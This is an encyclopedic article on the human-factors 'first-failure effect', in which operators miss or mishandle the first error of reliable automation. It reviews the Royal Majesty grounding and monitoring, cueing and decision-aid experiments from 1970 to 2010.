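# First-failure effects after long runs of reliable automation

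## What a first automation failure is and what it is compared with

A first failure is the first error that an operator experiences from a particular automated system, after a period in which the system made none. The operator might be a pilot watching an autopilot, a technician watching a chemical plant, or a driver whose car steers itself. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long suspected that operators are more likely to miss this first error, notice it late, or respond wrongly than they are with later ones. The first-failure effect, a name that dates from the 2000s, is the difference in performance when operators handle later failures of the same system better than the first. Some experiments find the effect and others do not, partly because they compare the first failure with different things.

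### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At about 22:25 on 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lane. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

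About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, as designed, estimating each new position from the last one using the ship's compass heading and speed. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimated positions, with no correction for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind slowly pushed the ship off its track.

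The autopilot was designed to sound a loud alarm if its own dead-reckoned position differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now dead reckoning from the same compass and speed inputs, so the two positions agreed all the way to the shoal. The officers' hourly plots on the paper chart could not reveal the error either, because they used coordinates from the same receiver. The depth alarm normally sounded at 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was set to zero, its harbour setting. A separate radio-navigation receiver, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, but the crew treated it as a backup.

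There were also visible signs of the error. On the last evening the chief officer picked up a radar target at about the time, bearing and distance he expected for the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane, and assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different one, which marked a wreck. The second officer, who had the next watch, never saw the following buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them. The NTSB reported that the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, though counting from the first drop-out in the ship's log gives about 33 and a half.

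The investigators thought that, after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have seen no need to check it against a second source of position. But the officers had seen the GPS drop out before, for a few minutes at a time, so this was not quite a textbook first failure. During those drop-outs, the map on the radar display jumped about and the position alarm usually went off. The failure in June 1995 was their first silent failure, one that the automation does not announce effectively, so that the operator has to notice it unaided. There was a one-second chirp, but the officers probably could not have heard it from the console. The earlier drop-outs may have made things worse by teaching the crew to expect a loud alarm when position data was bad.

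The people on the bridge had also experienced different amounts of the ship's long reliable run. The second officer had joined only on 1 May, less than six weeks before the grounding. And because an accident has no comparison group, nobody can say whether the same officers would have caught a second silent failure, or how they would have done on that route without automation.

A similar failure occurred in May 2022, when the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of grounding in the Great Barrier Reef after one of its three GPS units began to give false positions, probably because of an antenna fault. Neither the crew nor the coastal pilot guiding the ship knew of the fault, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024).

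### Reliability and the kinds of failure

The psychologist Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, defines the reliability of automation as one minus its failure rate. A reliability figure means little unless we know whether failures are counted per decision, per voyage or per some other unit. A warning system that makes a thousand decisions a day and gets 99.9% of them right fails about once a day, while a captain might never see a failure in a system that works on 99.9% of sea voyages.

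Automation that watches for events can miss one or raise a false alarm. Designers trade off these two errors when they set the threshold for a warning. Automation that advises can give a wrong diagnosis or recommend a wrong action, and an operator who acts on the wrong advice makes a commission error. Automation that controls something, such as an autopilot or a temperature regulator, can stop controlling it or control it badly.

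Loss of control may be silent, as on the Royal Majesty, or announced, as when an automated car issues a take-over request (a warning that the driver must resume control). A false alarm gives operators something to react to, but they can notice a missed event only if they happen to be looking at the raw data.

Whether a failure is silent also affects what an experiment can measure. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, divide the response to an unexpected event into noticing it, diagnosing it and acting on it. Surprise can slow all three steps, but noticing can fail altogether. The natural measure for silent failures is therefore the miss rate, the share of participants or events for which nobody detects the failure in the time allowed. An announced failure leaves the operator little to notice, so the experiment mainly measures how quickly and how well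 the operator responds.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an automation failure. Wickens includes hardware faults, software faults, and cases in which the machine works properly but does something its user did not expect. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in 2023 that researchers had defined the term either too narrowly, as only a fault in the automation itself, or too broadly, as any human misunderstanding of it. They proposed an intermediate category, the "systemic" failure, in which the automation works as designed but uses bad data from another part that has broken. The Royal Majesty's autopilot is a good example.

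In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke accepts the category but would broaden it, because real systems contain several people and machines, and it is often hard to identify a single thing that failed. Her example is a Boeing 737 MAX accident that resulted from both a failed sensor and Boeing's failure to draw attention to new automation.

The broader the definition of failure, the more likely it is that an operator has already experienced one, in which case the event under study is not the first. The workable rule is to count only errors that this operator has experienced from this system. Some cases are still hard to classify under that rule. The GPS drop-outs on the Royal Majesty were earlier failures of the same receiver, but they gave the crew no practice in detecting a silent failure.

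### Complacency, trust and expectancy

These words come up in nearly every explanation of a missed failure, and in ordinary speech they blur together.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire on the subject, lists the parts of complacency on which most definitions agree: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Whether a person counts as complacent therefore depends on which standard is used. On the Royal Majesty, a company circular required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but it did not tell them how or require them to compare the GPS with Loran-C. The officers plotted hourly fixes, as the captain had asked. They were clearly complacent by the standard of good seamanship, which calls for two independent sources, but apparently not by the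 captain's hourly rule.

Researchers often skip the standard and treat a missed or slowly detected failure as complacency. They then risk arguing in a circle, using the miss as evidence of complacency and complacency to explain the miss. To avoid this, they have to measure checking separately, for instance by recording where people look.

Trust is the operator's belief that the automation will do its job, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Wickens distinguishes this attitude from dependence, which is behaviour, and reports that the two are positively but often weakly correlated. People ignore automation they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves. They also use automation they distrust if they are overloaded or the boss insists. A drop in trust ratings after a failure is therefore weak evidence that people have started to check more.

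Expectancy is how likely an operator thinks an event is at a given place and time, and it guides where they look. It differs from trust, which is about the system, so a pilot can have little trust in an autopilot and still not expect it to disconnect in the next minute. When expectancy is low, people notice events late or miss them. High expectancy can also mislead people, as it did when the chief officer's radar showed a buoy just where he expected one.

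### Compared with what?

If half of the participants in an experiment miss an automation failure, their performance could be poor relative to several things, and researchers often don't distinguish between them.

A strict test for a first-failure effect compares the first failure of a system with later failures of the same system. Wickens and colleagues came close to this when they pooled flight-simulator studies in which pilots met unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway. The miss rate was 0.48 for events that were the first or only one in the experiment, and 0.29 for events that followed an earlier one. This suggests a first-failure effect, but many of the studies contributed to only one rate, and a later event could be the failure of a different system from the earlier one.

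A second common comparison is between people who supervise automation and people who do the same task by hand, whose performance on the same event is called the manual baseline. In one experiment that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people working manually. This difference is a disadvantage of automation in general, and it could be just as large on the tenth failure as on the first.

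Another comparison is between a failure early in a session and one late in it. A late failure follows a longer reliable run, which might make people complacent. It also follows a longer period of watching, and vigilance research reviewed in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* suggests that people get worse at spotting rare signals over time. Either could produce more misses, even if a first failure were no different from a second. It is unclear whether early or late failures damage trust more. *How Can I Trust You?* describes one study in which late failures did more damage and another that found the opposite, probably because their methods differed.

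The invented figures below show how these comparisons can give different results. In each study, one group does the task by hand and faces a critical event at minute 50. A second group uses automation that first fails at minute 50. A third uses automation that fails at minute 10 and again at minute 50. The entries are miss rates.

| Imaginary study | By hand, event at minute 50 | First failure at minute 50 | Second failure at minute 50 | First failure at minute 10 |
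|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

In all three studies, half of the operators miss a first failure after 50 minutes of faultless automation. Only study A shows a first-failure effect, because people who have already met one failure miss far fewer failures at the same minute. It shows no harm from automation, since people working by hand miss the event just as often. In study B, operators using automation miss more failures than people working by hand, and having met an earlier failure does not help them. In study C, people get worse as the session goes on, whatever they are doing. An experimenter who looked only at the third group in study C would find that its members miss 20% of first failures and 50% of second ones, which looks like a first-failure effect in reverse.

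In a single-failure experiment, the automation fails only once per session or per participant. Even if every participant misses the failure, the experiment cannot show that they would have caught the next one. It can still show that people do worse with automation if it includes a manual group, or that the timing of the failure matters if different groups meet it at different times.

*Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity and trust, uses "first failure effect" in a different sense, to mean that the first failure strongly anchors how people deal with the system afterwards. This could be true even if people handled the failure itself well.

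### Why the first failure may be the only one

With a very reliable system most operators never meet a failure, and those who do will rarely meet another. Wickens gives the example of a failure with a rate of 0.1% across the population, which for the typical user means never. Suppose that each operator uses such a system 100 times and that failures are independent. The chance of meeting at least one is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. The chance of meeting two or more is about 0.5%. So of every 100 operators who experience a failure, roughly 95 will never experience a second. (Independence is generous to the machine: a loose cable may well come loose again.)

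Failures can be even rarer in aviation. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours, and notes that their operators tend to underestimate the possibility of error. A pilot who spends 20,000 hours with such a system has about a 1 in 500 chance of ever seeing it fail. A pilot who expects never to see a failure is usually right, which is partly why experience does little to correct the expectation.

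If there is a first-failure effect, operators of such systems experience it in full and seldom get to use what they have learned. Wickens recommends staging a failure in training, so that a failure in service is no longer the first. Whether this helps depends on which comparison explains the misses. It should work if the misses have the same cause as in study A. If the cause is the one in study B, the practice failure would be wasted, and it would make more sense to give operators more of the task to do by hand. If it is the one in study C, the remedy is to change the length of the watch.

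## The monitoring experiments, 1970 to 2007

Psychologists were studying missed signals long before automation was common. In a typical vigilance experiment, a person watches or listens for a faint signal that comes many times an hour, and the experimenter counts how many the person catches as the session goes on. In 1970 Loeb and Binford used only one faint signal in a one-hour watch. This is much closer to supervising a reliable machine, where a person may wait a whole shift for anything to go wrong. It is also a slow way to collect data, since each hour shows only whether one person caught one signal. The experiment involved no automation, so trust in a machine could not explain a miss.

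Most of the automation experiments that followed used far more failures than this, and researchers did not return to one failure per session until the 1990s. The conclusions these experiments support about first failures depend heavily on how often the automation failed and whether people found out that they had missed something.

### Steering or watching

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, compared people who controlled a system with people who only monitored it. Of eighteen students, some used a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target on a small screen, and others watched a simulated autopilot do it. Normally the joystick's position controlled a mix of the cursor's speed and acceleration, but every so often it switched to controlling almost only acceleration, so whoever was steering had to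 think further ahead to keep the cursor steady. Participants squeezed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they didn't respond within six seconds, the system gradually returned to normal.

*The Internal Model*, a conference paper by Kessel and Wickens that seems to describe the same experiment, gives an average of five changes per 150-second trial, or two a minute. People who steered detected the changes faster and more accurately than people who watched. The accuracy measure took false alarms into account, because otherwise anyone could get a perfect score by squeezing the trigger constantly. A second tracking task for the left hand made detection worse, especially for those who steered, but they still did better than those who watched.

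After three days some participants swapped roles. Those who went from steering to watching did better than people who had watched from the start. People who switched from watching to steering had a small advantage on their first day of steering, but it was gone by the second. A control group watched throughout, and its members did no better in the second half of the experiment than newcomers to watching had done in the first half.

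Kessel and Wickens suspected that people who steer can feel the change through their hands. To test this, they compared a joystick that resisted movement with one that did not. *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on failure detection, reports that people did no worse with the loose joystick.

Gawron also describes a flight-simulator study by Ephrath and Curry (1977) that found the opposite. Fifteen professional pilots made landings in zero visibility, with the autopilot controlling all, part or none of the flight path. They took longer to detect a failure in an axis that they were flying by hand, and those were the only failures they missed altogether. To reconcile the two results, Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people notice failures if it gives them cues to the failure and leaves them enough attention to use those cues, but otherwise just adds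 work. This seems right for these two experiments, since a pilot landing blind in gusty wind has a lot more to do than a student chasing a target. It also implies that a manual baseline depends on how hard the manual job is, so one experiment's baseline can't be used to predict another's.

Kessel and Wickens's participants had spent a whole training day on the changes, expected several more in the next couple of minutes, and heard how they had done after every trial, so the experiment did not test first-failure effects. They had already learned whatever a first failure teaches, but the watchers still did worse. In a task like this one, then, automation continues to impair performance long after the first failure.

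### A conflict detector that failed twice

In the late 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning computer aids that would warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft might collide. Nobody expected the aids to catch everything, so controllers would still have to watch for conflicts the aids missed. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested whether people could do this. They used 40 students without air traffic experience and a console built to look like a radar unit.

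Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a label showing its altitude and speed. Sometimes three Xs replaced an altitude, which was easy to spot. At other times two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which students could discover only by comparing the numbers. Unnoticed events disappeared after 90 seconds. Half of the students had no aid, and the other half had one that showed a notice in a corner of the screen when two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude. Students with the aid then only had to find the two aircraft, which took them 6.6 seconds on average. The experimenters told them that the aid would miss a few pairs and that backing it up was an important part of the job.

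The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, about 15 minutes in and again in the last 10 to 15 minutes. Judging by the schedule of events, it caught the other 22 of the 24 pairs. The students without an aid faced the same pairs at the same times, which makes this one of the better manual baselines in the early literature.

| | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean detection time, with aid | 28.2 s | 26.0 s |
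| Mean detection time, without aid | 14.1 s | 23.9 s |
| Missed, with aid | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Missed, without aid | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

At the first failure, the aided students took twice as long as the others, a statistically significant difference, and some took very long. At the second failure, the two groups differed by only about two seconds, which was not significant.

Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the gap would be widest at the end of the session, because students would gradually come to depend on the aid. Instead, it was widest at the beginning, and the two groups missed almost the same number of events, so the researchers concluded that they had found no evidence of reduced alertness or worse detection with the aid. They suggested that the students had taken their role as a backup seriously, and noted that both groups gave similar ratings for effort and attentiveness.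 They cautioned that future systems would fail much less often than theirs, and that a definite answer might need long field studies in which errors were rare.

The same numbers can also be read as an early first-failure result. Having an aid clearly hurt performance only at the first failure. All 20 aided students eventually found that failure, so they then knew from experience, not just from the instructions, that the aid could miss a conflict. This would have given them good reason to start comparing altitudes again. If they did, the early failure stopped the growth in dependence that Thackray and Touchstone hoped to measure at the end.

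This reading has problems too. On the strict test for a first-failure effect, the aided students were only slightly faster at the second failure than at the first, and they were clearly worse at detecting it, with five of them missing it. (The average times must leave out the misses, because five entries of 90 seconds would have made the spread far larger than the one reported.) The gap between the groups closed mainly because the students without an aid slowed down by almost ten seconds. The result shows a first-failure effect only if the aided students would have slowed down by about as much had they not already seen the aid fail.

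That assumption is reasonable, because both groups watched the same display for two hours and afterwards reported about the same amount of tiredness. But the experiment could not test it without a group whose aid failed for the first time near the end. Thackray and Touchstone also tested the gap separately at each failure and did not test whether it had shrunk. Finding a significant difference at one failure but not at another is weak evidence that the gap changed.

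It is also doubtful that the aid performed well for long enough to make the students complacent. Only five or six events came before the first failure, and some were Xs, which the aid did not handle. The students may have left the altitudes to the aid from the start, as a sensible division of labour. They may also have been slow because they had less practice at finding pairs themselves, but this explanation does not fit very well. By the end of the session the unaided students had searched for all 24 pairs and the aided students for two, so lack of practice should have widened the gap.

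### Complacency with a dozen failures an hour

Thackray and Touchstone's students had one display to watch and little else to do, but pilots usually have other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) therefore gave participants other tasks to do while the automation ran. Participants used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, with several tasks in separate windows (a task battery). They manually kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. The third task, watching a set of engine gauges, was automated.

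The details come from *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report on 24 adults in either the same experiment or one very like it. Four gauges showed temperature and pressure, with pointers that wobbled around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle. Usually the automation caught this, a red warning light came on, and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, it failed silently. A green "OK" light misleadingly stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault corrected itself.

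For some participants, the automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. This comparison drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and hold that view more firmly if the device keeps behaving the same way. Automation with constant but low reliability might therefore make people more complacent than automation whose reliability varied.

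In the 1993 experiments, participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Both conditions averaged nine failures every 20 minutes, so the number of failures did not explain the difference. According to Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report, the variable-reliability group also did the tracking and fuel tasks just as well, so its higher detection rate did not come from neglecting other work. In a second experiment, where monitoring the gauges was the only task, detection was nearly perfect whether or not the reliability varied.

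This partly explains why Thackray and Touchstone found so little. People can back up an unreliable aid quite well when they have nothing else to look at, but they look at the gauges less when they have two other windows to attend to. Parasuraman and colleagues called their result the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance.

Whether "complacency" is the right word depends on what the participants were supposed to be doing. According to the 1992 report, the experimenters told them to focus on tracking and fuel management because the gauges were automated, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and they had to supervise it. Someone who checked the gauges about every 15 seconds would miss quite a few ten-second faults, but could fairly claim to have followed these instructions. This does not affect the comparison between the groups, since everyone had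 the same instructions. But it is hard to say that the constant group looked too seldom, because nobody set a standard for how often to look.

The other natural standard for comparison is how well operators do the task manually. Gawron cites a 1996 chapter by Parasuraman, Molloy, Mouloua and Hilburn on a study with the same three tasks. Participants who monitored the engine gauges manually detected 70% of the malfunctions, while those who backed up the automation detected less than 40%. Experienced pilots backing up the automation did somewhat better, but still detected less than 60%.

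A common objection to the 1993 experiments is that no real cockpit system fails as often as the automation they used. Even the more reliable version missed 12.5% of malfunctions, or 12 an hour. Nobody would install such a system, and a pilot who had one would switch it off. The 1992 report responded by extrapolating. It suggested, with little evidence, that complacency would still limit performance if reliability were between 99% and 100%. In the report's own data, people did equally badly with 87.5% and 56.25% reliability, so the experiment could not show how performance would change as reliability rose.

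The high failure rate is an even bigger problem for studying first failures, because the first failure came within minutes and all the others were later failures. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that people who have seen the automation fail will watch it properly afterwards. By the end of ten blocks, the automation had failed 20 times for participants in the more reliable constant condition and 70 times for those in the less reliable one. They had caught about a third of these failures, so they must have known that the automation was fallible, yet they went on missing the rest. One possible reason is that a miss had no consequences. The pointer went back to the middle after ten seconds and nobody said anything, so participants could easily have believed that they were catching nearly all of the failures.

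For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned the automation off altogether, leaving participants to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block. This was the closest the experiment came to a dramatic first failure. People in the constant group improved but still did not match the variable group, so even a large and obvious change in the automation's behaviour only partly got their attention.

### One failure per session

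In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman answered the objection about realism by cutting the failures to one per session. They repeated Loeb and Binford's design with automation added.

They divided 36 students into three groups of 12. One group did all three flight tasks at once, tracking and managing fuel by hand while automation handled the engine gauges. Another group only monitored the same automated gauges. The third did a simple visual vigilance task, much like those in traditional laboratory research. On the gauges, a warning light showed that the automation had dealt with a malfunction. When the automation failed, no warning appeared, and the participant had ten seconds to respond. After training, which included five minutes of practice without automation, everyone did two 30-minute sessions, each with one failure in either the first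 or the last ten minutes.

| Group | Detected in manual practice | Detected in the main sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Three flight tasks | 83% | 58% |
| Simple visual task | 83% | 42% |
| Gauges only | 100% | 88% |

Each group of 12 people faced 24 failures over two sessions, so the right-hand column corresponds to 14, 10 and 21 detections. In the three-task and simple-task groups, more people caught the failure when it came early in the session than late. The group with only the gauges did equally well at both times.

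The main result is that people often miss a failure even when it is the only one. The three-task group, whose work was the most like a pilot's, missed 10 of its 24 failures. The 1993 result was therefore not an artefact of very unreliable automation. The rarer failures were not harder to detect. People caught 58% of them, against 33% in the constant condition of the earlier experiment. The comparison is rough, because the earlier participants were different people and had four sessions instead of two, but one would not expect this result if rarity alone explained the misses.

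It is much less clear that automation caused the misses. The manual figure comes from the five-minute practice block, and people are probably most attentive just after learning a task. A better baseline would be half an hour of manual monitoring with a single malfunction. The drop from 83% to 58% could come from the automation, the longer session, the rarity of the event, or some mixture of these. The group with the simple visual task fell furthest, from 83% to 42%, even though its members had no tracking or fuel tasks to distract them. This result and the difference between early and late failures suggest that some of the loss was an ordinary decline in vigilance rather than an effect of trust.

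The group with only the gauges is hard to reconcile with that explanation as well. Its members also waited half an hour for one event, yet their performance barely declined. Perhaps four moving gauges are interesting enough to keep a person awake, whereas a simple display is not. If so, one of the other two groups missed failures because its members had too much to do, and the other because they had too little.

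There is also a small discrepancy in the practice figures. Molloy and Parasuraman appear to write that two of 24 participants missed the malfunction in practice, but a detection rate of 83% in each of two groups of 12 means two misses in each group, or four in all. If two is right, the combined manual detection rate was about 92%, and the fall afterwards was larger than the percentages indicate. This possible mistake does not threaten the conclusion, but each participant accounts for eight percentage points of a group's practice score, so the confidence intervals around these figures are wide.

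Later writers have treated this experiment as evidence about first failures, and it does provide some. Every participant met a first failure in one session and a second in the next. If there was a first-failure effect, people should have caught the second more often. The paper reports no order effects, so it does not show that later failures were easier to catch. It also does not show that first and later failures are equally hard to catch, because participants got no feedback between the sessions. Those who missed the first failure probably began the second session believing that the automation was perfect, so the second failure was in effect another first one for them. A useful analysis would compare people who caught the first failure with people who had never met one, but with 12 students to a group there would have been too few people for that comparison.

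This problem affects any experiment on silent failures, because people can't learn from a failure they didn't notice. The experimenter can either tell participants what they missed, which makes the next failure much less surprising than in real life, or say nothing, in which case later failures are still effectively the first for many participants. Thackray and Touchstone avoided this problem by luck, because all of their aided students noticed the first failure within the 90 seconds.

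### Three sessions with a reliable system

Two 30-minute sessions still give people little experience with a machine. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tracked how well people detected single failures over three sessions. As in the earlier work, participants did a flying task by hand while they monitored simulated aircraft displays for failures. The two studies varied how reliable the system was and how much thought it took to see that something was wrong on a display. The work seems to come from a doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004).

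Participants monitored badly when the system was realistically reliable. This differs from the 1992 report, in which 56.25% and 87.5% reliability produced the same performance. Both findings can be true if people treat all noticeably faulty automation alike and relax only when failures become very rare. Performance was also worse on displays that took more thought, and on those displays it declined further as people gained experience. Similarly, Thackray and Touchstone had found that after two hours students spotted the three Xs as quickly as at the start, but took much longer to find two matching altitudes. During a long, boring watch, operators may therefore remain much better at detecting failures they can see at a glance than failures they have to work out.

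The most relevant finding for first failures is that people's monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience with them. A first-failure effect would have improved monitoring, so either there was no such effect in these studies or it was too small to offset growing familiarity with a system that nearly always worked. As with Molloy and Parasuraman's second session, however, a participant who missed the failure in the first session, and did not find out, would have had no reason to be more careful in the second. The decline is what one would expect if many people never noticed a failure and saw each session as more evidence that the system was fine.

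Bailey and Scerbo also measured trust, which most earlier experimenters had only speculated about. As the system's reliability increased, trust rose and monitoring got worse. Bailey adds that participants who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and who said they used it more often, were poorer monitors overall.

Trust may well have made people stop looking, but the finding does not establish this. Higher reliability raises trust and also makes failures rarer, and rare events are harder to detect even for people who have no opinion about the machine. The link between individuals' trust and their monitoring is better evidence, since it does not depend only on comparing levels of reliability. But the causation could run the other way, with people who miss a silent failure trusting the system more than those who catch it because they never saw it go wrong. To tell which came first,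 an experimenter would need to measure trust before the failure, see whether it predicts who misses it, and record where people were looking in the meantime.

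## The first-failure effect is named and disputed, 2000 to 2010

In the monitoring experiments, the automation failed by not reacting to a fault. Around 2000, Wickens and his colleagues at the University of Illinois were studying automation that can also fail by directing people to the wrong thing. The term "first-failure effect" comes from that research.

### Displays that point at targets

Much of the Illinois work was for the US Army, which wanted displays that would help soldiers find targets. A computer estimates where a target is and marks the place with a cue, such as an arrow. The cue can appear on a handheld screen or on a helmet-mounted display, which overlays it on the soldier's view.

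*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, a much later paper by Warden, Wickens and colleagues on the same kind of display, explains how a cue saves time. Someone who inspects $n$ objects one at a time, taking $T$ seconds over each, will on average find the target about halfway through, so the search takes about $a + nT/2$ seconds, where $a$ is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A correct cue leaves one object to inspect, which reduces the time to $a + T$. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, a cue cut the average search from 10 seconds to 5. The researchers estimated $a$ at 4.6 seconds and $T$ at a third of a second, so nearly all of the remaining time went on confirming and responding. Users could save some of that time too by not checking the cued object, and would lose nothing by this until the cue was wrong.

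When the cue is wrong, a user who doesn't check it makes a commission error. The cue can also draw attention away from a real target elsewhere. Both problems may be worse when the cue is easy to follow. Warden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers used a cue that was right 85% of the time. When the cue was right, an arrow on a head-mounted display helped them more than a handheld screen did, but the arrow did more harm when the cue marked something that was not a target.

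Merlo, Wickens and Yeh (2000) named the first-failure effect in *Effect of Reliability on Cue Effectiveness and Display Signaling*. They used the term for a pattern in which the first wrong cue after a run of correct ones did more harm than later wrong cues. This comes close to the strict test for the effect. The pattern makes sense for this kind of error, because a soldier who follows an arrow to a bush and finds nobody behind it learns, without being told, that the arrow can be wrong.

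The later journal article from this research, *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003), has a different emphasis. It reports two experiments in which people looked for hidden targets while doing a monitoring task on either a helmet-mounted or a handheld display. Both experiments varied how precisely a cue marked the target's position, the first on a fairly empty display and the second, over a wider range of precision, on a crowded one. On the fairly empty display, people did better with the helmet for cued targets, however precise the cue, because they did not have to keep looking down. They did no better with it for uncued targets. When the helmet display also showed irrelevant information, they found targets less well than with the handheld display, and the disadvantage grew with the amount of information they had to inspect.

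The article's abstract does not mention a first failure, although later writers cite the article as evidence that people rely too much on automation before it first fails. The experiments mainly tested where to put a cue and how much else to show with it. They also varied the cue's precision, which is different from making it fail. An arrow a few degrees off still leads to roughly the right place, and a user who finds the target nearby may not think the arrow was wrong.

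In *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention HMI 02-03*, Wickens and Xu (2002) reviewed experiments on imperfect automation and distinguished the harmful effects of a first failure from those of later ones. They found only a weak relationship between how reliable the automation was and how badly its failures affected people.

The distinction may help explain that weak relationship. Until the first failure, people using an aid that is right 80% of the time and people using one that is right 99% of the time have all seen it work perfectly. When that failure comes, the two groups differ in how many successes they have seen, and perhaps in what the experimenter told them, but neither has yet experienced the long-run failure rate. A study that averages over first and later failures mixes people who have learned that rate with people who have not.

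### Battlefield decisions and air traffic

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied aids that recommend a decision in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants had to decide, under time pressure, which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit on a simulated battlefield. They also had a secondary task.

The experiment compared four kinds of aid. One, which the researchers called information automation, organised the relevant facts but left the participant to choose. The other three were forms of decision automation that narrowed the options to different degrees, and the most extreme gave a single recommendation. Each aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

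People worked faster with reliable advice than without an aid. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more for people using decision automation than for people using information automation. At 60% reliability, mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds. A likely reason is that people can follow a good recommendation without looking at the facts behind it, but they still have to read a summary of the facts before deciding.

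Reviewers cite this experiment in support of the first-failure effect. Accuracy and response time need to be read together, because a participant who accepts bad advice without checking will be quick and wrong, while one who spots the problem will probably be slow and right. If people become slower but more accurate after the first failure, they have learned to check. If they only become slower, they are more hesitant but no better at telling good advice from bad.

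Better performance at later failures could still have other causes. People improve at an unfamiliar task with practice, with or without an aid, and the decision on which the aid first fails may be a hard one. The reliable run before the first failure was also probably short. If errors came at random, an aid that was right 80% of the time would give an average of four correct recommendations before its first mistake, and one that was right 60% of the time would give an average of one and a half. Such short runs are unlikely to make people complacent, so a large effect under these conditions would suggest that people start with high expectations of automation rather than needing a long run of successes to form them.

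Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) did not find the effect consistently. *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance* reports their study of a cockpit display that predicts the paths of nearby aircraft so that pilots can avoid them. These predictions go wrong when another aircraft does something unexpected.

One obvious difference is the type of aid. A predictor display gives pilots information and leaves them to choose a manoeuvre, so it is closer to Rovira and colleagues' information automation than to their decision automation. In their experiment, the information aid's mistakes harmed performance less than the decision aid's, at least at the higher reliability. If a first mistake does little harm, performance has less room to improve afterwards.

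The errors may also have been easier to see, because a traffic display keeps updating and a pilot watching it can see another aircraft leave its predicted path. A wrong battlefield recommendation looks like a right one until someone works through the distances. *Learning From the Slips of Others* points out that automation errors stand out more when people could easily do the task themselves. Judging whether an aircraft is still on a line is easier than choosing the best of many possible engagements in a hurry.

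The role of feedback is less clear. The monitoring experiments suggested that people learn little from a failure they never notice, so good feedback should produce a larger first-failure effect. But an error that is obvious afterwards is often fairly obvious at the time too, and if people catch the first one, there is no first-failure effect. The effect should therefore be clearest when people easily miss an error as it happens but soon discover it, as when an arrow points at an empty bush.

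Neither of the two experiments cited in favour of the effect depended on a run of correct trials before the first error that was anything like the years of good service before the Royal Majesty's grounding. A longer run might strengthen the effect, but a difference of a few trials is unlikely to explain why one experiment found it and another did not.

### The verdict in 2010

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of research on why people rely too much on machines, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) called the evidence for the effect equivocal. Some experiments had found worse performance at the first failure, but the traffic-display study had not found it consistently. Lee and Moray's experiments in the 1990s had given some reason to expect the effect by showing that trust falls after a fault. But Parasuraman's own work in 1993 had shown people missing most of the automation's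 failures session after session.

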